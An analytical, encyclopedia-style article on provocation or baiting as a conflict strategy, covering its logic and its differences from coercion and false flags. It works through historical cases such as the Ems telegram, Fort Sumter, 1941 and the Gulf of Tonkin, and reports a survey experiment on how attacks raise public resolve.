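# Provocation and baiting: inducing an opponent to escalate first

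## What it means to make an opponent escalate first

Provocation, or baiting, is a strategy in which one party to a conflict tries to make an opponent escalate visibly because the provoker stands to gain from the escalation. Governments have used it before wars, insurgents use it against governments, and footballers use it against each other. It can work because third parties often treat the side that strikes first as the aggressor and give their sympathy and help to the other side.

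The strategy involves three roles. The *provocateur* wants to be struck, and so tries to provoke the *target* into escalating. The *observer* is a third party, such as an ally, a voting public, a court or a referee, whose support or sanction depends on how it interprets the conflict. Without an observer, the provocateur gains nothing from being struck. A conflict may also have several observers who disagree about it.

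Baiting runs through four steps:

1. The provocateur commits a provoking act that stays below the threshold at which observers would speak of an attack.
2. The target reacts above that threshold, where observers can see it.
3. The observers judge who is at fault.
4. The provocateur gains from their judgement.

In an invented football match, a midfielder treads on an opponent's ankle while the referee is following the ball. By the time the opponent turns and shoves him in the chest, the referee is looking. He shows the opponent a red card, and the midfielder's team plays the last half hour against ten men. The referee is right about everything he saw, but he didn't see the midfielder's foul.

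A real match comes close to this. In the round of 16 at the 1998 World Cup, Diego Simeone of Argentina fouled David Beckham of England, Beckham kicked out at him, and the referee sent Beckham off. Argentina won on penalties. *Argentine admits foul play over Beckham* (Hodgson, 1999) reports Simeone's admission that the kick had no force and deserved only a yellow card, but that he went down well and "the referee fell into the trap". The English public, a second observer, also blamed Beckham, the target. FIFA's *When David met Diego* (2016) recalls death threats and burning effigies. Steps two to four are all present, but step one is doubtful. In the interview behind Rediff's *Simeone admits trying to get Beckham sent off*, Simeone says that he "took advantage" of the kick, which is different from making the tackle to draw it. The referee also stood close by, so the trick depended on making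 the second foul look worse, not on hiding the first.

Step two is the puzzling one because it needs the target's cooperation. A target that sees the trap can refuse to escalate, which ends the chain. Malis (2025), in *Collusion Among Adversaries*, asks how it can be in one side's interest to provoke and in the other's to be provoked.

### Escalation, thresholds and the first blow

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, more violence is not always escalation, and even a minor change can be. The thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target purely because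 the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

Baiting depends on the target's threshold for responding and the observers' threshold for calling an act an attack. The first act to cross the observers' threshold is the *first blow*, whatever came before it. A provocateur needs an act that crosses the target's threshold but not the observers'. Such acts exist because observers miss some provocations and consider others lawful, petty or too ambiguous to count.

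Gradual pressure has the same property. *Dangerous Thresholds* contrasts two parts of the American war against Japan, neither of them a case of baiting. The campaign against Japanese shipping grew from near insignificance until it had destroyed Japan's economy, but no single action in it changed the terms of the war, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo changed them in one night. An observer looking for the moment when things got worse will notice an event like the firebombing and overlook a campaign like the one against shipping.

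A first blow can serve as a *casus belli*, an event that a party uses to justify going to war. It can also be a *casus foederis*, an event that triggers an alliance, as an armed attack on one NATO member does under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, in September 2001. But allies may also consider what led to the first blow. Italy and Romania had treaties with Austria-Hungary in 1914 and did not come to its aid. Winston Churchill later wrote that the casus foederis had not arisen, because the attacks on Austria had not been "unprovoked".

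### What the provocateur gains

The first possible gain is support. Malis describes a leader who wants to fight but needs the backing of another party, such as the voters, the legislature, a patron state or, if the leader is a general, the civilian government. The leader must first convince that party that the foreign opponent is hostile. A hostile move by the opponent is better evidence of this than the claims of a leader who already wants war.

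An opponent's first blow can also provide a legal justification for using force. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so a state under attack may use force that would otherwise be unlawful. In *How to Start a War*, a study of eight historical cases, Maddox (2016) sees this right as a main attraction of the strategy.

Lastly, a pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. It need not convince a court or last long. Maddox concludes that the deception usually wears off within days of the outbreak of war, but by then it has confirmed the beliefs of people who already favoured violence and will take part in it. He had already classed his eight cases as provocations, so they provide little evidence of how often the tactic fails.

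### Baiting and its neighbours

Scholars use the word "provocation" for different things. *On Provocation*, by the political scientist Todd Hall, uses it for acts that state actors perceive as intentional and wrongful challenges, and that lead through outrage to rash aggression. The outrage need not be planned. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) defines provocation by its result. Because threats and force make a target expect to suffer more if it resists, they should weaken its resolve, yet they often seem to strengthen it. This rise in resolve is better called the *provocation effect*, to distinguish it from the strategy. A provocateur exploits the effect, but governments also produce it unintentionally.

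Maddox defines "strategic provocation" by its purpose, as the use of deceptive tactics to instigate violence against one's own state. Baiting is broader because it requires neither a state nor deception, so an open and truthful insult counts if it leads the opponent to escalate first. It is also narrower because it excludes attacks that never happened.

A coercer threatens or inflicts harm to make the target back down, while a provocateur fails if the target backs down. Coercion assumes, according to Peace Science Digest, that holding out would be too harmful for the target. The economist Sandeep Baliga, in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, describes extremists who attack without expecting their enemy to withdraw: "They want to suck you into a bigger fight". The bigger fight is then supposed to force the withdrawal, so a provocateur may have a coercive aim in the long run and still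 need the target to refuse in the short run. An ultimatum can serve either strategy, depending on whether the sender hopes the target will comply or refuse. A challenger may also provoke a target to test it. Nurullayev (2022), in *Provocation & Resolve in International Politics*, finds evidence that a challenger can use provocation to learn how resolved a target is and adjust its bargaining afterwards. For that purpose, a mild response is as informative as a violent one.

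In a false flag operation, a party carries out an attack and blames it on someone else. In August 1939, German operatives staged a Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz. That November, the Soviet army shelled the Russian village of Mainila, blamed Finland and invaded it four days later. Maddox counts both as strategic provocation, but neither is baiting, because neither Poland nor Finland had struck. In baiting, the target must strike a blow that the acting party did not stage. This distinction matters because a false flag fails when observers learn who fired, while baiting can survive that discovery because the target did fire. Baiting can also begin with deception without becoming a false flag. Bismarck edited the Ems telegram in 1870, but the French declaration of war that followed was real.

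A party that pre-empts strikes first because it believes an attack on it is imminent, accepting the blame in return for a military advantage. A provocateur wants the opponent to strike first, and gives up that advantage so that the opponent takes the blame. Provocation may still lead the opponent to pre-empt if it makes an attack look imminent. Norway in 1940 involved both a plan to provoke and a claim of pre-emption. Allied planners meant to mine Norwegian waters, provoke a German reaction and occupy Norwegian ports once Germany showed signs of acting. German ships were already advancing up the coast when the mines were laid on 8 April. At Nuremberg the German defence called the invasion of Norway pre-emptive, but the tribunal rejected the argument because no Allied invasion had been imminent.

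**Unintended spirals.** In a spiral, each side arms or threatens out of fear of the other, though neither wants to fight. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) traces such conflicts to uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived. The paper's 2025 version gives the example of China's defence minister Wei, who said at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference, that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. The American side took this as escalation, while the Chinese side maintains that he had only restated the existing position.

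A party that baits its opponent acts because it expects a reaction, whereas a party in a spiral would not have acted if it had known how the other would react. A measure that prevents spirals can therefore encourage baiting. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends that governments state openly which acts they would consider seriously escalatory, since an adversary that escalates by mistake needs information before it needs threats. But a provocateur can use the same statement to choose which acts to commit.

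In 2001 the political scientist John Mearsheimer gave the name **bait and bleed** to the strategy of drawing two rivals into a long war while the baiter stays out and keeps its strength. Catherine the Great told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains to push Vienna and Berlin into French affairs, so as to have her own hands free. Unlike a provocateur, who is attacked and joins the fight, Catherine meant to stay out of it. She would also have gained from the damage her rivals did to each other, regardless of how observers judged the conflict.

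*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, models two decision-makers who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and a third player, the extremist, who sends public messages. When hawkishness on one side makes hawkishness more attractive to the other, a hawkish extremist can set off a "fear-spiral" that leaves both decision-makers worse off. This is related to baiting but does not closely match it.

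Real operations can mix these types. Maddox opens with a 1697 incident in which an Iroquois agent induced a man known as Esquire Tom to attack English colonists and let the blame fall on the Piscataway. The aim was to make the English and the Piscataway weaken each other in a war. Maddox classifies the incident as strategic provocation. By the tests above, it was a false flag used to bait and bleed. The plan failed because the colonial governor investigated before he retaliated.

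### The same act from outside

The tests for coercion and for spirals depend on what a party wanted, but outsiders see only what it did. Maddox concedes that one of his own warning signs has this problem, since troops waiting to exploit a provocation may be indistinguishable from troops stationed for defence. Similarly, a government that sends a patrol into land its neighbour also claims may be asserting its claim, protecting the people who live there, or hoping for an ambush, and the soldiers and the route would be the same in each case.

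One could ask whether the government would have sent the patrol if it had been certain that nobody would shoot. A patrol that asserts a claim would be worth sending even then, unlike one sent as bait. But a government may have every right to patrol, intend to do so regardless, and still be pleased when the shooting starts. In such a case, the way it patrolled is better evidence of its motives than the decision to patrol. For instance, it may have sent a smaller and more exposed patrol than the claim required. Even that is weak evidence, since careless planning also produces exposed patrols. Plain statements of purpose would be stronger evidence, such as the words about provoking "the North's attack" that Malis quotes from the South Korean martial-law episode of 2024.

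Observers who look only at who struck first reward baiting, but accepting any claim of provocation gives every attacker an excuse, and attackers know how to use it. Maddox recounts that Hitler cited Polish provocations along the border when he declared war on Poland on 1 September 1939.

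## How provocation is carried out, and four disputed cases

Maddox lists ten tactics from his eight cases, but most prepare the public for war or exploit the attack after it happens. The provoking acts must cross the target's threshold but not the observers', and they fall into five kinds.

### Five kinds of provoking act

A public insult takes almost no resources, and it challenges the target's leaders in front of their own people, where silence may look like weakness. It is deniable because observers rarely treat words as an attack, and the words may even be true. Impossible demands work similarly, and Maddox finds them in every operation he knows of. In West Florida in 1810, an American agent helped settlers form a convention that claimed powers the Spanish authorities could not concede. When the local Spanish official wrote to request troops, the settlers intercepted his letter and used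 it to justify storming the fort at Baton Rouge. These methods fail if the target answers the insult only in words or accepts the demand.

Lawful presence in a contested place, such as a patrol or a supply convoy, is deniable because the sender can call it routine. In 1846 General Zachary Taylor moved American troops into a strip of land that both the United States and Mexico claimed. According to Maddox, the aim was to draw a Mexican attack that President Polk could use to justify a war. If the target lets the troops pass, the bait fails, but the sender gains a stronger claim to the place and so loses little by trying.

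A party can also make a small gain that the target cannot easily reverse, such as an outpost on a disputed ridge. The target must then use force or accept the loss, and observers may think the ridge too small to fight over. The occupier can claim that it is only holding its position. Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, mentions fears that China's artificial islands in the South China Sea, and American naval operations there, might start a wider conflict. Most parties that take territory this way want the territory and would prefer that nobody fired, so the seizure alone is poor evidence of baiting. The seizure fails as bait if the target gives up the ridge, or if observers treat the seizure itself as the first attack.

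A government can harass an opponent with small raids, stray shells and low flights, each too minor for observers to call an attack. This relies on observers overlooking the gradual campaign. Maddox points out that constant fire along a border also makes it hard for them to tell who is shooting. The government can blame local commanders or proxies. The tactic fails if the target responds at the same low level or publishes a convincing record of all the incidents. It can backfire if one raid kills so many people that observers call it an attack.

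Finally, a party can place something vulnerable, such as a lightly armed ship or unarmed people, where the target may attack it. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, civil rights campaigners marched peacefully towards police who were likely to attack them. The party can deny that it meant to provoke an attack, because the exposure looks like carelessness or courage. It can also look like a tripwire, a small force that a state stations in danger to convince an enemy that any attack will bring in the rest of its army. Unlike bait, a tripwire succeeds if nobody attacks. Bait can fail even if it draws an attack, because the losses may be heavier than the provocateur expected or the public may learn that its leaders exposed their own people on purpose.

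### The Ems telegram, 1870

In 1870 Spain offered its vacant throne to Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia. France protested, and the candidacy collapsed on 12 July. The next day the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, approached Wilhelm in the spa town of Ems and demanded that he promise never to approve such a candidacy again. The king refused. His official Heinrich Abeken telegraphed an account to Bismarck, the chancellor, with permission to publish the demand and the refusal.

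*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* prints both texts. In Abeken's, the king decides not to see the ambassador again and sends an adjutant to explain that the prince's withdrawal is now confirmed, so he has nothing further to say. Bismarck cut the confirmation, and in his version the king hears the demand, refuses to receive the ambassador and has nothing more to tell him, which reads like a breach between the two governments. Bismarck also added an opening clause reporting that Spain had already officially told France of the withdrawal, which made Benedetti's demand look gratuitous, although he maintains in his *Memoirs* that he struck out words "without adding or altering anything".

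Bismarck was editing an internal report for the press, although Maddox describes a doctored letter from Wilhelm to Napoleon III, the French emperor. The edit was easy to defend, since the king had authorised publication and the events had happened. According to the commentary to *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version (Page 1)*, the short text let Germans see an unacceptable French ultimatum and let the French see a rude rejection of a sincere effort to settle the crisis. France declared war on 19 July. The observers who mattered most were the south German states, which had defensive treaties with Prussia but had not joined its confederation. They entered the war on Prussia's side and then joined the new German Empire.

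The best-known evidence of intent is Bismarck's own account. In the *Memoirs* he recalls telling two generals that evening that "it is important that we should be the ones attacked", and predicting that French touchiness would bring the attack about. But he wrote this about twenty years later, when he had a reputation for cunning to protect. Wetzel (2008), in *A Reply to Josef Becker's Response*, cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that such a recollection is evidence of what Bismarck thought in 1892, not in 1870. The source text is also in some doubt. Becker (2008), in *The Franco-Prussian Conflict of 1870*, notes that nobody has found the original that Bismarck claimed to have shortened in the Prussian archives, although the German edition of Bismarck's collected works prints a text of it.

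Becker argues that Bismarck wanted a "provoked defensive war" and used Leopold's candidacy for the Spanish throne to get one. Wetzel and the German historian Eberhard Kolb think the candidacy had a peaceful purpose. Wetzel points out that Bismarck claimed to be satisfied when Leopold turned the throne down in 1869, and that Napoleon III had backed away from war in 1866 and might have done so again. Another historian, William Langer, held the French responsible for the war. Becker quotes Hans-Ulrich Wehler's warning that it would be naive to expect a candid written admission from a politician like Bismarck. That warning is fair, but it only explains why proof may be missing.

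Radax (2011), in *Die Kraft des Taktischen*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that Bismarck's plan for Spain had failed by 12 July and that Prussia faced a public humiliation, partly because of Bismarck's own tactical errors. In this account, Bismarck then counter-attacked to avoid looking beaten, and at the least accepted the risk of war. This seems the most plausible reading because it fits both Bismarck's surprise at the French reaction to the candidacy and his aggressive editing of the telegram afterwards. If so, the telegram could have been bait even if the candidacy was not.

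### Fort Sumter, 1861

When Abraham Lincoln became president in March 1861, seven southern states had seceded, but a federal garrison under Major Robert Anderson still held Fort Sumter in the harbour of Charleston, South Carolina. The day after the inauguration, Lincoln learned that Anderson had only six weeks' supplies left, as Burlingame recounts in *Abraham Lincoln*. Lincoln had just pledged to hold all federal property in the seceded states. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Sumter Conundrum* reports Anderson's estimate that resupplying him would take 20,000 trained troops. It also notes that the fort's ownership was ambiguous even if one accepted secession, because Congress had authorised and paid for it.

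Lincoln decided to send food and notified the governor of South Carolina in advance, promising to land no soldiers or weapons if nobody resisted. In *Simon Cameron to Captain Gustavus V. Fox, April 4, 1861*, the War Department ordered Fox, who led the expedition, to try to deliver the provisions first. If the Confederates opposed him, the navy was to use its "entire force" to open a passage for both troops and supplies. In *Gustavus V. Fox to Captain Daniel*, Fox instructed the man taking in a boatload of provisions to turn back at once if anyone fired. The Confederates therefore had to either let the food reach the garrison or fire on a supply boat backed by warships.

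The Confederates attacked before the expedition could reach the fort. According to Macmillan's *Attack on Fort Sumter*, Robert Toombs, the Confederate secretary of state, warned President Jefferson Davis that an attack "will lose us every friend at the North". Davis ordered it anyway, and Anderson surrendered after 33 hours of bombardment. The attack united much of the North behind Lincoln, but when he called for troops in response, four more southern states seceded.

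Davis and his vice-president, Alexander Stephens, both claimed in their post-war memoirs that Lincoln planned this, according to RealClearHistory's *Who's to Blame for Civil War's Opening Shot?* (2019). Both had an obvious interest in making the charge. The historian Charles Ramsdell made a scholarly case for it in 1937. According to the summary on Tulane University's *Reflections* site, he argued that Lincoln could escape his predicament by inducing the southerners "to assume the aggressive and thus put themselves in the wrong". The relief expedition did this by forcing them either to let the fort grow stronger or to shoot.

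Two documents seem to support Ramsdell. In *Abraham Lincoln to Gustavus V. Fox, May 1*, the president reminded Fox that both of them had expected the attempt to help the country's cause "even if it should fail". That July, Senator Orville Browning wrote in his diary that Lincoln had told him the plan had succeeded, because the fort did more service by falling than it otherwise could. Lincoln certainly knew the risk. In a letter reproduced in Tulane University's *Initial Problems at Fort Sumter and Fort Pickens*, his navy secretary, Gideon Welles, had advised against sending provisions because he would not recommend "a course that would provoke hostilities".

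However, Lincoln was writing to console an officer whose mission had failed, so he had a reason to dwell on its benefits. A note to another copy of the letter, *President Lincoln writes to Gustavus Fox*, argues that he admits only to a risk worth taking. The historian David Potter held that Lincoln sent food rather than reinforcements because this offered at least a chance of avoiding war, and that the bombardment was therefore a failure of his policy. James Randall, another historian quoted by Tulane University, added that wanting the other side to fire the first shot, if there was one, is different from manoeuvring to have it fired. Richard Current and Kenneth Stampp took a position between Ramsdell and Potter, arguing that Lincoln accepted a likely fight because withdrawal was also dangerous. Withdrawal could have given the Confederacy legitimacy, encouraged more states to secede and persuaded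 European governments to recognise it. According to Tulane University, Lincoln may also have expected a brief contest. American Heritage's *Who Started War*, a review of Current's book, goes further and treats the conflict as inevitable, with both presidents merely accepting it.

Lincoln would almost certainly have sent the food even if he had been sure nobody would shoot, since resupplying the garrison would have let him hold the fort and keep his pledge. So the decision to resupply was probably not bait. But the advance notice and the order to deliver provisions first suggest he was arranging for the Confederates to be blamed if they did shoot.

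### Germany and Japan, 1941

In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt was supplying Britain in its war against Germany, but neither Congress nor most of the American public wanted to declare war. For a provocation to work, an enemy's first attack would have to persuade them. Roosevelt has been accused of trying to provoke such an attack in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

On 4 September 1941 the American destroyer *Greer* followed a German submarine for hours and reported its position to a British aircraft, which dropped depth charges. The submarine fired a torpedo at the *Greer* and missed. A week later Roosevelt told the public that the Germans had fired first, without mentioning that the *Greer* had been tracking the submarine. He announced that the navy would no longer wait for German warships to strike in waters it was protecting. In October a submarine sank the destroyer *Reuben James*, killing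 about a hundred sailors. Congress still didn't declare war, and in November the House of Representatives voted to loosen the neutrality laws by only 212 to 194.

In the Pacific, Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in July after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The freeze cut off most of Japan's oil. Some historians think he meant to allow limited sales and that his officials turned the freeze into a full embargo. If so, it is a poor example of a planned provocation. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later.

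The most famous document is the diary of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. On 25 November, after a meeting at which Roosevelt warned that Japan might attack within days, Stimson wrote that the question was "how we should maneuver them into the position of firing the first shot" without too much danger to the United States. The men at the meeting expected Japan to strike British or Dutch possessions or Thailand, and they doubted that Congress would fight for those. Current, who later wrote on Sumter, argued in 1953 that Stimson's problem was how to make such an attack count as an attack on the United States. On this reading, the sentence is about how Congress would judge a Japanese move that was already coming, although read alone it sounds like a plan to bait Japan.

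Two other documents are relevant to Roosevelt's intent. In August, Winston Churchill told his cabinet that Roosevelt had promised to wage war without declaring it and to "become more and more provocative" towards Germany. Churchill was reporting a private conversation to ministers who needed encouragement, so he had a reason to exaggerate. At the start of December, Roosevelt ordered the US Asiatic Fleet to charter three small vessels, put a naval officer and a couple of guns on each, and station them off Indochina to report on Japanese movements. The fleet's aircraft were already watching those waters. Kemp Tolley, who commanded one of the vessels, the schooner *Lanikai*, later concluded that Roosevelt had meant her as bait. She was still in Manila Bay when the war began.

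John Schuessler, in *The Deception Dividend* (2010), argues that Roosevelt welcomed war by the autumn of 1941 and tried to manufacture events that would shift the blame for it onto the enemy. Dan Reiter, in *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (2012), disputes Schuessler's view of Roosevelt's aims and of how much he relied on deception. The Atlantic evidence supports Schuessler on deception, since Roosevelt's account of the *Greer* was misleading. The evidence of baiting there is weaker, because Roosevelt had reason to protect the shipping route to Britain even if no submarine had ever fired. The order for the three small vessels is harder to explain unless they were meant as bait, but it led to no incident.

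### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

By the summer of 1964 the United States was running two operations off North Vietnam. South Vietnamese commandos in fast boats harassed the coast with raids under 34A, a covert American programme that Washington could deny. American destroyers patrolled nearby to collect electronic intelligence, and Washington considered these patrols lawful. On the night of 30 July the commandos shelled two North Vietnamese islands. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer *Maddox* after she had passed near one of those islands, and hit her with a single bullet.

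President Lyndon Johnson protested but didn't retaliate. He sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, and more coastal raids followed. On the night of 4 August the two ships reported another attack, and Johnson ordered air strikes. Historians now generally agree that this second attack never happened and that the crews had misread their instruments in the dark. On 7 August Congress authorised Johnson to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces, with only two senators voting against. Members of Congress had heard little about the raids. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told senators that the navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese actions and knew of none.

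Malis presents the incident as a provocation that made it much easier politically for Johnson to escalate later. He also writes that Johnson sent the ships "to be attacked again", but cites no document showing that this was Johnson's purpose. Surviving records do show that Johnson and his advisers understood the connection between the covert operations and the incident. On 3 August Johnson told a former treasury secretary by telephone that the North Vietnamese probably wanted to stop the operations. The next day the director of the CIA, John McCone, told the National Security Council that the North Vietnamese were reacting defensively to the attacks on their islands.

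Stronger evidence of a wish to provoke comes from a month later. On 3 September the Pentagon official John McNaughton proposed actions likely to provoke a North Vietnamese military response that would provide "good grounds for us to escalate if we wished". A few days later William Bundy of the State Department considered provoking a response by sending naval patrols closer to the coast and linking them to the 34A raids, but advised against it for the time being. So officials did think of the patrols as possible bait. Yet Bundy treated deliberate provocation as something the government might add to its policy, which suggests he did not think it was already doing so.

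Participants and historians also disagree. George Ball, a former under secretary of state, said in 1977 that many officials had been looking for an excuse to start bombing and that the patrols were primarily meant to provoke. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (1996), concluded that the administration had not planned the incident and sincerely believed the report of a second attack. Johnson's restraint on 2 August favours Moïse, since a president who had set a trap is unlikely to have ignored the only real attack it produced. The reported attack of 4 August, which led to the air strikes and the resolution, never took place, so it was not a case of baiting.

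### What the cases share

In all four cases the provoking party had another reason for what it did. Bismarck had news to publish, Anderson needed food, Britain needed its convoys, and the navy wanted intelligence. Even foreseeing a violent reaction does not prove baiting. Cho recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, McNamara preferred a naval blockade to an air strike because a strike might provoke a Soviet response. He considered the enemy's reaction as carefully as a provocateur would, but did so to avoid it.

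Much of the evidence for intent also dates from after the event. Bismarck described his reasoning two decades later, Lincoln wrote to Fox after Sumter had fallen, and McNaughton made his proposal after Congress had passed the resolution. People who benefit from an enemy's attack may come to believe that they planned it. Stimson wrote his diary entry before Pearl Harbor, so hindsight can't have influenced it, but its meaning is ambiguous.

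The provoking party often controlled what observers knew about events before the first blow. Bismarck cut part of the king's message, Roosevelt omitted the *Greer*'s pursuit, and McNamara kept the raids from the Senate. At Sumter, by contrast, Lincoln announced his expedition to the governor, and this openness made the Confederate attack look worse. The targets also had their own reasons to fight. Japan was already planning to expand by force, and Malis suggests that France in 1870 gained from fighting before Prussia grew even stronger. A provocation may therefore affect when a war starts and who appears to be at fault more than whether it happens.

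### The attempts that nobody remembers

These cases are famous because fighting followed, so they make baiting look more reliable than it is. When a target ignores a provocation, the result is only an unanswered insult or an uneventful patrol, and few historians look for a plot behind it. Maddox mentions some failures in passing. In East Florida in 1812, an American agent brought a small army to the Spanish fort at Fernandina, but neither side would fire first, and the nine Spanish soldiers inside eventually surrendered. The agent had taken the fort without being attacked, which left him no justification for taking it, and Madison's government disavowed him after criticism at home and abroad. In June 1845, Mexico gave way to an American show of force that Maddox interprets as an attempt to draw an attack. Polk's administration made three more attempts over the following year, so even the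 war that began in 1846 came after at least one failure. In 2024, North Korea did not respond to the South Korean drone flights that Malis describes as provocation. And if Roosevelt was baiting Hitler in the Atlantic, he was failing too, because Hitler had ordered his navy to avoid incidents with American ships.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose governments make 100 attempts at baiting and the target strikes in 20 of them. Historians identify 18 of those 20, because wars are closely investigated, but only 4 of the 80 attempts that failed. The record contains 22 attempts, of which 18 drew an attack. Baiting appears to work 82 per cent of the time, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

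People also make the opposite error. After a war begins, they search the preceding weeks for a culprit and may classify an ordinary patrol or a clumsy telegram as bait. This adds apparent successes to the record but no failures, because nobody investigates an ordinary patrol that met no resistance. Nobody has a reliable count of failed attempts, so the historical cases can show how baiting works but not how often it succeeds.

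## Why targets strike back

The Confederates fired on Fort Sumter despite Toombs's warning that they would lose their friends in the North. A target that escalates in full view helps the provocateur and also suffers from the fighting itself. Yet a threat or a raid often makes the target more determined to fight, which is known as the provocation effect.

### Why escalation can look like the better choice

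People may want revenge for an insult or a killing even if revenge gains them nothing else. Daly and Wilson, cited by Dafoe and colleagues, found that 57 of the 60 tribes they studied held to the principle of a life for a life. Many cultures also expect an honourable man to answer an insult with violence, so backing down brings shame as well as material loss.

This can outweigh the expected losses from fighting. In an invented example, a government expects a loss of 50 from a border war and 30 from giving up a disputed ridge, so it is ready to give up the ridge. The other side then kills several of the government's soldiers there. The government now expects a bloodier war, with a loss of 60, but giving up the ridge would also leave the dead unavenged, which raises the loss from that choice to 70. It therefore fights, even though the killings also raised the expected loss from war.

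A government that feels no shame may reach the same decision to protect its reputation for resolve. If it backs down once, others may challenge it again, so it may fight over something worthless to protect things it values. Woodrow Wilson argued this way about German attacks before the United States entered the First World War, warning that accepting "a single abatement of right" would lead to many other humiliations. Striking back may impress rivals considering a challenge, but it may also alienate the allies and neutrals who will judge which side started the fight.

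Leaders also have to consider their own public. If voters punish a leader for backing down, escalating can be safer for the leader even when it is bad for the country. Cho describes a survey experiment in which Gottfried and Trager found that aggressive language in a foreign threat made the target's public disapprove more of a large concession.

A provocation can also make the target fear that a bigger attack is coming and will find it unprepared. Suppose the target would lose 100 units in a surprise attack, 60 if it started the war itself, and nothing if it waited and no attack came. It does better to strike first if it puts the chance of an attack above 60 per cent. If its allies would desert it for striking first, adding 20 to its losses, it should wait until the chance exceeds 80 per cent. A provocation that raises its estimate from 30 to 70 per cent would then cause a war only if the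 target overlooked what its allies would do.

Finally, the target may misunderstand what the provocateur wants. A firm response makes sense if a rival is testing the target's resolve, but it is a mistake if the rival wants to be struck. Governments readily assume that they are facing a test. When Russian military planes entered Swedish airspace in September 2014, the Swedish armed forces called it a test of readiness. The provocateur's aim can be unclear even years later. Dafoe and colleagues describe the attacks of 11 September 2001 as arguably an attempt to make the United States reduce its military presence in Saudi Arabia and its support for Israel, in which case they failed badly. But they also mention the view that Osama bin Laden wanted to draw the United States into a costly war in the Middle East, which would mean the attacks worked.

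### A survey experiment on American resolve

History alone can't show that attacks raise resolve. Two countries may already be heading for war when one of them attacks, or the target may always have been willing to fight for what it had but never needed to. To avoid these problems, Dafoe and colleagues described an invented crisis to 1,761 Americans in February 2016 and varied the details at random. They recruited the respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their design and analysis in advance. Their pilot studies, including one in China, had produced similar results.

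Every respondent read that the United States and China disagreed about American military operations in the East China Sea and that both were increasing their patrols. Half read that experts considered the American forces there superior, and the rest read that experts considered them inferior. Each respondent then read one of five versions of what happened next.

| Version | What happened | Would use force if necessary |
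|---|---|---|
| Control | No incident | 40% |
| Attack | A Chinese plane shot down an American plane, killing the pilot | 64% |
| Collision | A Chinese plane made several close passes and hit an American plane on the third, killing the American pilot | 58% |
| Near miss | A Chinese plane made several close passes, but nobody was hurt | 46% |
| Accident | An American plane crashed in a storm, killing the pilot | 43% |

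The survey also asked what economic cost, how many military deaths and how much risk of war the United States should accept to assert its claims. The attack raised the share willing to accept at least a low risk of war from 42 per cent in the control group to 58 per cent, some economic cost from 57 to 66 per cent, and some military deaths from 27 to 38 per cent. But only 9 per cent would use force even if it risked war, compared with 5 per cent in the control group. Information about which side was stronger made little difference to the answers.

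The attack also made respondents think China was more likely to be planning to expand its military presence, so it may have raised resolve simply by making China look more dangerous. Comparing the collision with the near miss addresses this problem, because the two scenarios describe the same dangerous flying and differ only in whether chance led to a death. Respondents in the two groups had similar beliefs about China's strength and intentions, but support for force was 12 percentage points higher after the collision, and willingness to accept economic costs rose from 58 to 66 per cent. The increases on the other two measures were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because respondents might infer from a collision that the Chinese pilot had taken greater risks.

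The accident served as a placebo to test whether people want to fight on merely because they have already lost something. It had no detectable effect on any of the four measures. In this experiment, a death raised resolve when the opponent's aggressive behaviour caused it, but not when a storm did.

To find out why, the researchers asked respondents how important various considerations had been, on a scale from 0 to 3. The importance of punishing China rose by 0.41 points after the attack and 0.23 after the collision. Honouring the dead pilot mattered about half a point more in both versions than after the storm. Avoiding a costly conflict became slightly less important but remained the main concern overall. The importance of maintaining America's reputation barely changed after the attack and rose by 0.14 points after the collision, which is weak evidence of an effect. The answers therefore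 support revenge and honour as motives more than reputation. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people don't always know their own motives.

Dafoe and colleagues studied the provocation effect, not the strategy, so their results need some care when applied to baiting. In the attack version, China has already struck first, so an American response would be retaliation. The near miss is closer to the kind of harassment that observers overlook. The researchers did not compare it with the control group, but support for force was only 6 points higher after the near miss. With about 350 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The collision had a much larger effect, which suggests that harassment is much better bait if someone dies. However, a death also makes observers more likely to call the harassment an attack.

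### Tying the adversary's hands

In theories of crisis bargaining, a leader "ties his hands" by making a public commitment that would be damaging to break. Cho argues that a provocation can tie the adversary's hands by making it harder for the adversary to back down. He gives two reasons. Anger makes people more willing to take risks, at least for a while. An insult or humiliation also puts more honour at stake in the dispute, even for people who normally care little about honour. Both effects can influence leaders directly and through the public, whose mood limits what leaders can do.

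A government that would have conceded may therefore come to prefer war. If this happens on both sides, they can end up fighting over something neither was originally willing to fight for. Cho calls the result an inadvertent war, one that the parties enter deliberately but did not intend when the crisis began. He also points out that when a government only wants to coerce, its threat may convince the adversary that it is serious and still fail, because the threat has also made the adversary more determined.

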